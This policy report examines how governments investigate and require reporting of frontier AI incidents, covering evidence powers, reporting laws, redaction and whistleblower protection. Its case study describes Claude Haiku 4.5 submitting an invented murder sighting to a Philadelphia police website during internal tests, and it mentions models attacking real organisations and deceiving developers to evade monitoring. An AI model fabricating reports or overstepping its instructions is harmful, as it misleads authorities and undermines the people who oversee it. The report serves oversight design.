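State attorneys general can usually demand documents and testimony under consumer protection laws before they decide whether to sue. California's attorney general also enforces SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes that law as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. Once a lawsuit begins, whether the plaintiff is a state or a private party, each side can obtain evidence from the other under the court's supervision. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, for example, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to The Pulse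 of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If it suspects a breach, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or testimony, and ask a court to enforce it. It can also order companies to answer questions for an industry study without suspecting any of them. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC cannot bring criminal charges. It would also find it hard to pursue a case over an internal test that damages a stranger's computer, since the company may not have misled any customer.

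The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supply, offers another way to compel evidence. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains that section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Biden administration relied on the act when it ordered developers to report safety test results, but President Trump later revoked the order. Congress last renewed the act in 2019, through September 2025, so any use of section 705 now depends on a later renewal.

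CAISI, the federal body with the most relevant technical skill, can examine a model after an incident only if the developer agrees. The table compares these bodies with their European counterparts.

| Body | Documents | Testimony | Inspection or model access | Search warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Yes | Yes | Mainly through a warrant | Yes, with a judge's approval |
| State attorney general | Usually | Usually | Varies by state | Only for crimes, and only in some states |
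| FTC | Yes | Yes | Limited | No |
| CAISI | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No |
| EU AI Office, for general-purpose models | Yes | No general power | Extensive access to the model | No |
| EU AI Office, for products built on a developer's own model | Yes | Interviews during inspections | Remote or on-site inspection | No, though some inspections need a judge's approval |
| National authorities in the EU, for most other AI systems | Yes | Varies | Inspections, training data and sometimes source code | Varies |

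### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has powers designed specifically for AI developers, which it has been able to use against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), national authorities handle most other AI systems, while the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

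An inquiry into a model normally starts with a request for information. The AI Office sent its first requests in August. It asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents some of these companies. A company that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

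If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the developer may have to provide, including the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts after considering factors such as any contracts they have had with AI companies in the past 12 months. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides, so developers do not choose their own examiners.

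The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. This stops the company from learning the tests, but it could hinder another body tracing an intrusion through the same system. The evaluators should therefore keep their own complete log.

If the Commission has initial evidence of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

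The rules differ for products. Amendments to the AI Act, which CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) dates to 27 July, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as a company's chatbot running on its own model. The exceptions include systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, interview people and order a company to keep all relevant data, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These powers cover AI systems, so the AI Office may have no right to enter a developer's premises if an incident involves an unreleased model that is not yet part of any product.

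The amended act also settles in advance several possible conflicts between authorities. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises must send the Office a reasoned request through its country's single contact point. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. The Office must tell the relevant national authority before it inspects a company or restricts a product. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get information about the model inside it, the Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days.

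Naming one lead body is sensible, but four months is a long time to wait after an incident, because a company may have deleted its logs or replaced the model by then. The contact points may not all be ready either. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of theirs, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The report also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as a member, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

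### How American aviation sets priorities

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the companies.

When an aircraft crashes, the NTSB's inquiry has priority over those of other federal agencies. Its investigators take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders. Other agencies may take part and may question witnesses themselves, but they don't help determine the probable cause. The NTSB brings in technical staff from the manufacturer and the airline, who know the aircraft best, but excludes their lawyers and insurers.

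If the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that the circumstances of a crash reasonably indicate an intentional criminal act, the NTSB must hand priority to the FBI, but it can continue its own inquiry. Even before that decision, if a federal law enforcement agency tells the NTSB that it suspects such a crime, the two agencies must work together to preserve the evidence.

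At the end of an investigation, the NTSB publishes a report with the probable cause and safety recommendations. It cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Courts may not admit any part of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, so the board does not have to write with a jury in mind. Victims can still use the underlying facts, including individual investigators' factual reports, and hire experts to argue about fault. Witnesses do not get immunity, and the NTSB often publishes their interviews. These rules therefore protect the independence of the board's judgement more than the secrecy of what people tell it.

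Congress wrote the handover rule in 2000, after friction between the FBI and the NTSB over witnesses and evidence in the TWA Flight 800 case. The plane exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The FBI suspected a bomb or missile and ran a criminal investigation alongside the NTSB's for 16 months. The FBI found no sign of a crime, and the NTSB eventually concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault.

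For AI, the handover rule would have to specify whose intention counts. An AI agent might break into a company without any person intending it, even though the same act would be a crime if a person did it on purpose. A safety investigator should keep priority if no person intended the break-in, but the FBI should take over if a hacker or employee directed the agent. Investigators may not know on the first day which of these happened, so they should handle the evidence from the start as if a court might need it.

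### How Congress undid Oliver North's convictions

The Iran-Contra affair shows what can happen when nobody has the final say over which investigation takes priority. In the mid-1980s, officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, helped run the scheme. By early 1987, an independent prosecutor, Lawrence Walsh, was building a criminal case while committees of both houses of Congress prepared public hearings.

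North refused to incriminate himself, so Congress obtained an order granting him use immunity. He then testified for six days in July 1987 on live national television. Walsh had foreseen the danger, so his team had already filed evidence with the court under seal to prove that they had gathered it before the hearings. His lawyers also avoided the news coverage.

A jury convicted North on three charges in 1989, including helping to obstruct Congress and destroying documents. An appeals court set the convictions aside the following year. The prosecutors had avoided North's testimony to Congress, but witnesses at the trial had watched it, and it might have refreshed or changed their memories. The court required prosecutors to show, line by line if necessary, that North's testimony had not influenced the evidence. In 1991 a key witness, the former national security adviser Robert McFarlane, said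 that North's testimony had influenced his own. Walsh then dropped the case.

Congress may still have been right to hear North quickly, since the public had a strong interest in learning how the administration had evaded the law. But giving him immunity led the prosecution's case to collapse. The same could happen after an AI disaster if a committee immunised a senior engineer before prosecutors had recorded what other witnesses remembered. Under federal law, the attorney general can delay an immunity order requested by Congress by a few weeks but cannot veto it.

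### Rules for settling collisions

All bodies with an interest in an incident should first agree to preserve the evidence, even if they have not agreed on who will lead the investigation. One order to the developer could serve all of them, and it should cover the logs, the exact version of the model, the test software and staff messages. The AI Office's power to order companies to keep data is a useful example because the Office can use it without first finding fault.

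Each body should check with the others before it interviews staff or announces an inquiry. These checks need not reveal much. An official could ask whether a prosecutor objects to interviews with six named engineers, and the prosecutor could ask for a two-week delay without explaining why.

If there is no sign of deliberate wrongdoing, the body looking for the cause should normally lead, because other people may be exposed to the same fault. A reasonable suspicion of an intentional crime should move priority to prosecutors. The rule should also allow priority to move back, so that a weak suspicion does not delay safety work for 16 months. If a dangerous model is still running, the body with power to restrict it should act immediately and settle the question of priority later.

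The bodies should share technical facts freely, subject to security restrictions, but not compelled statements. A prosecutor can safely receive a server log that existed before anyone testified. If a witness has testified under immunity, the safety investigators should keep the transcript from prosecutors and other witnesses. Nobody should grant immunity until prosecutors have had time to take and seal the statements they need.

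These rules also need someone to settle disputes, which is easier within one government than between several. The NTSB's priority binds only federal agencies. A federal law could also give an AI investigator priority over state agencies, but it could not bind the European Commission, whose cooperation on evidence and timing would be voluntary.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model left the name and contact fields blank and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page.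 The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH quotes the company's admission that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". After reading the transcript, Anthropic thought the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change that view.

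The tip ended up in the website's spam and never reached the police unit that vets tips. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. If the reason was the blank contact fields, a tip from a model that filled them in might have got through.

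Anthropic told police that it had discovered the submission on 28 September. The police department says Anthropic notified it on 7 October, although ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) gives 8 October. They met on 8 October, and police announced the incident the next day, shortly before Anthropic published its own report. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. Anthropic also briefed the White House about incidents involving government agencies.

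The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By the department's own dates, the delay was closer to three months, since Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. Faster reporting after discovery could have saved nine days at most, so an investigator should concentrate on why nobody noticed the tip sooner.

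In October, police said they were reviewing the matter with the city's Law Department, its Office of Innovation and Technology and the mayor's executive team, according to Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*. The press accounts mention no other outside investigation. Anthropic had earlier agreed to let METR investigate four cases in which its models attacked real organisations, but the false tip was not one of them.

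Several other bodies could have looked into it. The table gives a sensible order, with the evidence each would need.

| Order | Body | What it would need to find out | Evidence to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Philadelphia police and the city's technology office | Whether the tip affected the murder case, and whether there were others | The submission, its time and network address, and the spam records |
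| 2 | Philadelphia's district attorney | Whether any person knowingly arranged a false tip | The model's full transcript, its instructions, and staff messages about the test |
| 3 | A technical investigator, such as CAISI or METR, with Anthropic's consent | Why the model invented a sighting, why the test allowed it, and why nobody noticed for 72 days | The exact model and test software used on 18 July, the other pages visited, and any monitoring alerts |
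| 4 | California's attorney general or the FTC | Whether Anthropic broke a legal duty or misled the public | The safety policies then in force, and records of decisions between 28 September and 9 October |
| 5 | City, state or federal lawmakers | Whether a new rule would prevent similar incidents | The earlier findings, and counts of similar incidents at other developers |

The district attorney's part should be short. Pennsylvania law makes it a crime to pretend to give police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. That describes what the model did, but the law applies to a person who acts knowingly, and nothing made public suggests that any employee knew about the tip before 28 September. A quick check of the transcript and staff messages could confirm that none did, and the technical investigator could then take the lead.

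California's attorney general would also have difficulty, because a critical safety incident under SB 53 generally involves death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, and a tip that went to spam probably does not qualify. If Claude Haiku 4.5 is on sale in the EU, the AI Office could ask for documents about how Anthropic monitors its models, but it might not consider a harmless incident in Pennsylvania worth investigating. Many bodies could have obtained part of the evidence, but none had a clear duty to find the cause.

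Ending the test and adding a validation step were sensible precautions, but an investigator would need the original setup, including a copy of the software from before the change, to repeat the test. The investigator might also need to repeat it many times. If the model sends a false tip in one of every 1,000 attempts, 1,000 repeats would have about a 63 percent chance of showing the behaviour at least once, and about 3,000 would have a 95 percent chance.

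The murder victim's family also has an interest in the case. Any public report should leave out the victim's name, as the police did in October, unless it is needed.

### Proposals for an incident investigation board

In a 2016 opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. Independent experts would review plans for important systems, monitor them in use and investigate disasters. An AI incident board could have a narrower role and only investigate disasters.

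The events of 2026 strengthen the case for a separate board. Anthropic says it began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found attacks by its own models dating back to April. It later found the January attack. The Next Web reported the scale of the search in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who support licensed verifiers, point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents, confirmed what happened or required the companies to disclose them. They want the FRONTIER Act's IVOs to do this. But an IVO that had approved the failed safeguards would have a conflict of interest that a separate board would not have.

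The closest American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to study major cyberattacks. Its members came from government and the technology industry, and critics worried that some worked for competitors of the companies under review. The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate. In a severe 2024 report, it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email accounts. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An AI board would need its own statute, subpoena power and members whom the government could not easily remove during an inquiry.

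Some object that a board would have too many incidents to investigate. California's attorney general has cited 80 incidents at OpenAI alone, and Ziosi expects serious ones to become more frequent. The NTSB handles more than a thousand civil aviation accidents a year by giving most a brief inquiry and saving large teams for the worst, which suggests that an AI board could cope in the same way. The false tip might merit two investigators for a few weeks, mainly because the same weakness in another test could have caused real harm.

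The objection that the board might not find a cause is harder to answer. Engineers can usually trace a crash to a part or a decision, but researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The board could still establish which safeguards were missing, who knew, and how often the model repeated the behaviour. In the Philadelphia case, it could recommend blocking form submissions during tests on live websites even if it did not know why the model invented a sighting.

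Developers may object that deep access would expose trade secrets or make a model easier to steal. Investigators could reduce these risks by working on the developer's own computers, as long as the developer could not edit their findings. Victims may fear that a bar on using the board's report in court would protect companies. Aviation's version of the bar should largely meet that concern, because it leaves the facts available to victims.

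Delay may be the most serious practical problem. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major report, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period. An AI board would have to publish urgent warnings within days and preliminary facts within weeks. It would sometimes be wrong and have to issue corrections, but a complete account of a model that nobody uses any more would come too late to prevent much harm.

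## Incident reports, reporting lines and what is published

Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police after discovering that its model had sent a false murder tip, and no frontier AI law clearly required it to tell them. Information about an incident has to get from the developer to an overseer, then to other overseers and the overseer's own superiors, and eventually to the public. Lawmakers have written detailed rules for the first step but have left much of the rest to officials' discretion.

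### What developers must report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the enacted text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
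- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 list the same four kinds of incident in almost the same words. Under all three laws, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before it causes harm.

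The EU's code of practice, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A company that signs the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, whether or not it injures anyone. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed.

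The July text of the U.S. House bill, *The FRONTIER Act*, also covers any unauthorised access to weights and any loss of control. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, the bill's sponsors cut the deadline from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours. Trahan's November revision would expand incident reporting and let states keep stricter rules. The table uses the July text.

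| Rule | In force | Usual deadline | Who receives the report | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
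| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after reasonable belief | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code of practice | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days after awareness | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | AI Act confidentiality rules | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act |
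| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Not law | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | State attorneys general may opt in to receive reports | $1 million per violation per day |

In all three states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

New York nearly adopted California's 15-day deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it and wanted companies to report only confirmed incidents. Legislators secured the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" test. The test may matter more than the shorter deadline, because a company can take weeks to confirm what happened in a break-in.

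The first report to a state can be very short. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company may amend its report later but doesn't have to. The European code requires much more, including an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report must analyse the root cause and describe any related pattern of near misses. New York could require more without a new law, because New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office consider requiring further information after an incident.

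The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the European maximum is $300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a report that arrived 30 days late could cost $30 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws do not clearly limit penalties for a continuing violation to one a day, so a court might impose several a day. The state penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these laws set no fine for ignoring it.

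### A theft of model weights, hour by hour

Suppose a large developer has signed the European code and operates its models in all three states. In March 2027, after the New York and Illinois laws have taken effect, someone steals the weights of its best model. The table also shows what would happen if the July FRONTIER Act were in force alongside the state laws.

| Time | What happens | What the rules require |
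|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | An engineer notices a large overnight transfer from the server that holds the weights | Nothing until the company knows or reasonably suspects what left the server |
| Monday 1 March, 3 p.m. | The security team confirms that someone used a stolen password to copy the weights | The EU's five days begin, as would the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours |
| Thursday 4 March, 3 p.m. | The team is still tracing the thief | The FRONTIER Act report would be due |
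| Saturday 6 March | The team finds the outside server, but the files have gone | The first report to the AI Office is due |
| Monday 22 March, 10 a.m. | A hospital in Ohio reports that attackers used the stolen model to disable its equipment, injuring a patient, and are threatening other hospitals | The state deadlines begin |
| Tuesday 23 March, 10 a.m. | The threats continue | A suitable police or public-safety body must have heard from the developer |
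| Thursday 25 March, 10 a.m. | The developer confirms how the attackers used the model | Reports are due in New York and Illinois |
| Saturday 3 April | The incident is unresolved | An update to the AI Office is due, if the first report arrived on 6 March |
| Tuesday 6 April | The incident is still unresolved | The report to California is due |

California could therefore learn of the theft 36 days after the developer confirmed it, and a month after the AI Office did. If the developer argued that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its own investigators finished on 2 April, California's deadline would move even later, to 17 April.

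The states' 24-hour rule has a gap. Suppose the developer had learned on 10 March that the thieves were preparing to attack hospitals. The rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, but a theft counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Read literally, the rule would not require the developer to warn anyone until someone was hurt or killed. A court might read the rule more broadly, and a responsible company would call the FBI on the first day anyway.

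The developer could also dispute whether the theft "resulted in" the injury, since the attackers chose to target the hospital. Under European law, a company that wanted to avoid reporting could instead claim that a theft with no known victim was not yet a serious incident. The code names theft of weights as a reportable breach, but it gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms such as death and damage to property.

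Lawmakers could fix most of these problems by making developers report any suspected copying of weights, whether or not it has caused harm. Overseers could then warn other developers about the thief's methods and prepare for misuse of the model. The FRONTIER Act's wording may be too broad, because "unauthorized access" could include an employee opening the wrong folder. Developers could report minor lapses like that in a quarterly list.

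The public would not learn about the theft in March under any of these laws. If the developer were listed on an American stock exchange, securities rules would normally require it to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident was material. Investors could therefore read about the theft on Friday 5 March, more than two weeks before any state deadline began.

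### One reporting window or several

A developer could save time by sending one report to one office, which would pass it on. The United States has tried to do this for cyberattacks. In 2023, a council led by the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, and seven more proposed requirements. The council recommended a common definition, deadline and form, and possibly a single web portal.

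Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. Once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule, the Act will require companies to report major incidents to the agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed the law. Lawmakers may face a long delay if they wait for everyone to agree on one definition.

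The stronger argument for a single window in frontier AI is that one office could compare incidents. Suppose the same criminal group steals an employee's password from each of three developers, and the developers report to three different governments. Each government would see one ordinary theft, but an office that received all three reports might see that the thefts were connected. Saving paperwork is a weaker argument, because there are only a few developers and a large company can manage the five or six reports it might have to send after a serious incident.

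But relying on one office is risky because it could misjudge a report and would be an attractive target for intruders. In January 2024, intruders broke into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything but warned that they might have had access to site security plans. A collection of reports on how thieves steal model weights would need better protection.

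A common form sent to several bodies at once would keep most of the benefit without relying on one office. New York's law already works partly this way. If the state accepts a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own, developers that follow the federal rule must send New York a copy when they report to the federal government.

California and Illinois could accept a federal substitute too, if it is at least roughly as strict as their own rules. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would probably qualify in all three states. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS. A seven-day deadline might satisfy California, but it is more than twice as long as New York and Illinois allow. Illinois also requires any substitute to include independent audits.

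### Who else hears

An overseer that receives a report often decides whether to tell anyone else. California's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office must consider telling the state attorney general but may decide not to. California could therefore know about a theft for weeks without telling New York.

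This discretion is most dangerous when the report embarrasses the person who controls it. Suppose a testing centre inside the Commerce Department warns that a model is unsafe, the Secretary of Commerce lets the company release it, and the model then causes a disaster. If the centre reports only to the secretary, the secretary can withhold its account of the warning. The centre's staff may also soften future warnings because they know the secretary will read them.

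Illinois has a better arrangement. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every incident report to go to both the emergency agency, which answers to the governor, and the attorney general, whom voters elect separately, so the governor could not keep an incident from the attorney general. American inspectors general similarly report to both Congress and the head of their agency. California and New York could easily copy this, since adding a second recipient takes almost no extra work.

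An overseer that publishes everything it receives poses the opposite danger. Developers would tell it as little as the law allowed, and intelligence agencies would probably stop sharing secrets with it. People disclose more in confidence, as aviation shows. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences and removes their names before sharing the reports. The system has collected more than two million reports. The same approach could help AI overseers learn about near misses, but it would not suit crimes such as the theft of model weights.

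California must publish a yearly summary of incidents from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The summaries must combine the information and leave out companies' names. They may be hard to write because there are so few developers. If a state received two reports in a year, a description detailed enough to be useful would probably identify the company. Ziosi stresses that California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The state will also have to decide how much of that information the public can use.

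### Redaction, delay and dissent

Under SB 53, developers may remove material from the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. These are reasonable safeguards, but the company decides what to remove and can easily misclassify embarrassing information as a trade secret.

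Illinois also lets developers redact reports that go to the state. A developer must send the emergency agency and the attorney general a redacted copy of its annual audit, and if they ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it. Officials would have to enforce the law using an audit the company had redacted. They should receive the full text and decide with the company what the public may see.

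A good redaction removes what an attacker could use and keeps what a reader needs to judge the risk. If an auditor gets past a model's biological-weapons filter in 24 of 200 attempts, the public report can give the 12 percent success rate, how serious the answers were and whether the company has fixed the problem. The prompts that worked belong in a confidential annex for the company and the regulator. Under GAO's standards for government audits, auditors take this approach and disclose in the public report that they have left something out.

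Some information is dangerous to publish only for a limited time. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. The securities rules on cyber incidents also allow a delay, but only if the US attorney general decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. An AI overseer could hold back a description of a jailbreak for a fixed period. Any extension should require a new written reason, because a temporary delay otherwise tends to become permanent.

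Reports can also be delayed for political reasons. In October 2019, a British parliamentary committee sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference. He did not clear it for publication until after the general election that December, and it appeared in July 2020. British law lets the prime minister remove passages that would harm the intelligence agencies, but the committee must state whether anything has been removed. An AI overseer's reports should carry the same statement, and should have a publication date that its superiors cannot postpone without giving a public reason.

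Members of an oversight body should also be free to publish their disagreements. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. He threatened to take his name off the report unless it included his own assessment, which appeared as an appendix. In it, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

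A dissenter could exercise this right without publishing secrets by following the same redaction rules as everyone else. The developer should also be able to publish a reply. At present, a developer may control what outside investigators publish, as OpenAI could after the Hugging Face breach.

### Employees and outside evaluators

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has failed to report an incident. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously, and must send them monthly updates on any investigation.

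These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overheard a plan to hide a theft would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has a similar rule and also lets covered employees report to its emergency agency. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though the state's labour law gives employees some protection.

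The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Republican Senator Chuck Grassley, would give federal protection to current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger, to their managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress. An employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. An employee who won could get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

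Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want several changes. The bill doesn't protect employees who report that a company has broken a state AI law, a large omission while most American frontier AI rules come from the states. For some dangers, the employee must also show that the company failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase no other federal whistleblower law uses. A company could point to almost any response and argue that the employee had no protection.

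The bill also largely omits outside evaluators. Suppose a researcher at an evaluation organisation finds that a developer left its worst test results out of a report to regulators. The researcher has no contract with the developer. Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably not protect this researcher against the developer, and propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would help, but a developer can also retaliate by ending the organisation's access, so the protection should cover the organisation as well.

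The European code's wording goes further. It suggests that one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information acquired through work for the company. That could include an outside evaluator, although the code gives non-retaliation as an example, not a firm rule. The code's chairs also urged the AI Office to open its own channel for whistleblowers, which it did in November 2025.

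The federal bills on incident reporting have been less consistent about whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. A regulator that depends on companies to report their own incidents especially needs employees who can tell it about incidents the companies leave out.

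### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke company policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

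The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

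The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff send to outsiders, even a trusted evaluator, because a careless message could expose a security weakness or a customer's data. It could also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone who told an evaluator something awkward. An investigator would need to read the messages and the policy, find out what METR had permission to see, and check whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff the same way.

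Even if the researchers were passing on a safety concern, the whistleblower rules might not have protected them. SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act protect reports to government bodies and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. An employee can therefore have a duty to help an outside evaluator without clear protection for answering its questions truthfully.

This gap matters more now than it did at the time of the dismissals, because OpenAI agreed in November to give METR and three other evaluators deep access to its internal systems. Evaluators will learn less from that access if staff are afraid to answer their questions. The agreements should state what employees may discuss, and a named person should settle doubtful cases quickly. Lawmakers could also protect good-faith disclosures to any evaluator that a developer has formally engaged, provided the evaluator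 keeps the information secure and can pass serious concerns to a regulator.

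## Inspectors general and what they can reach

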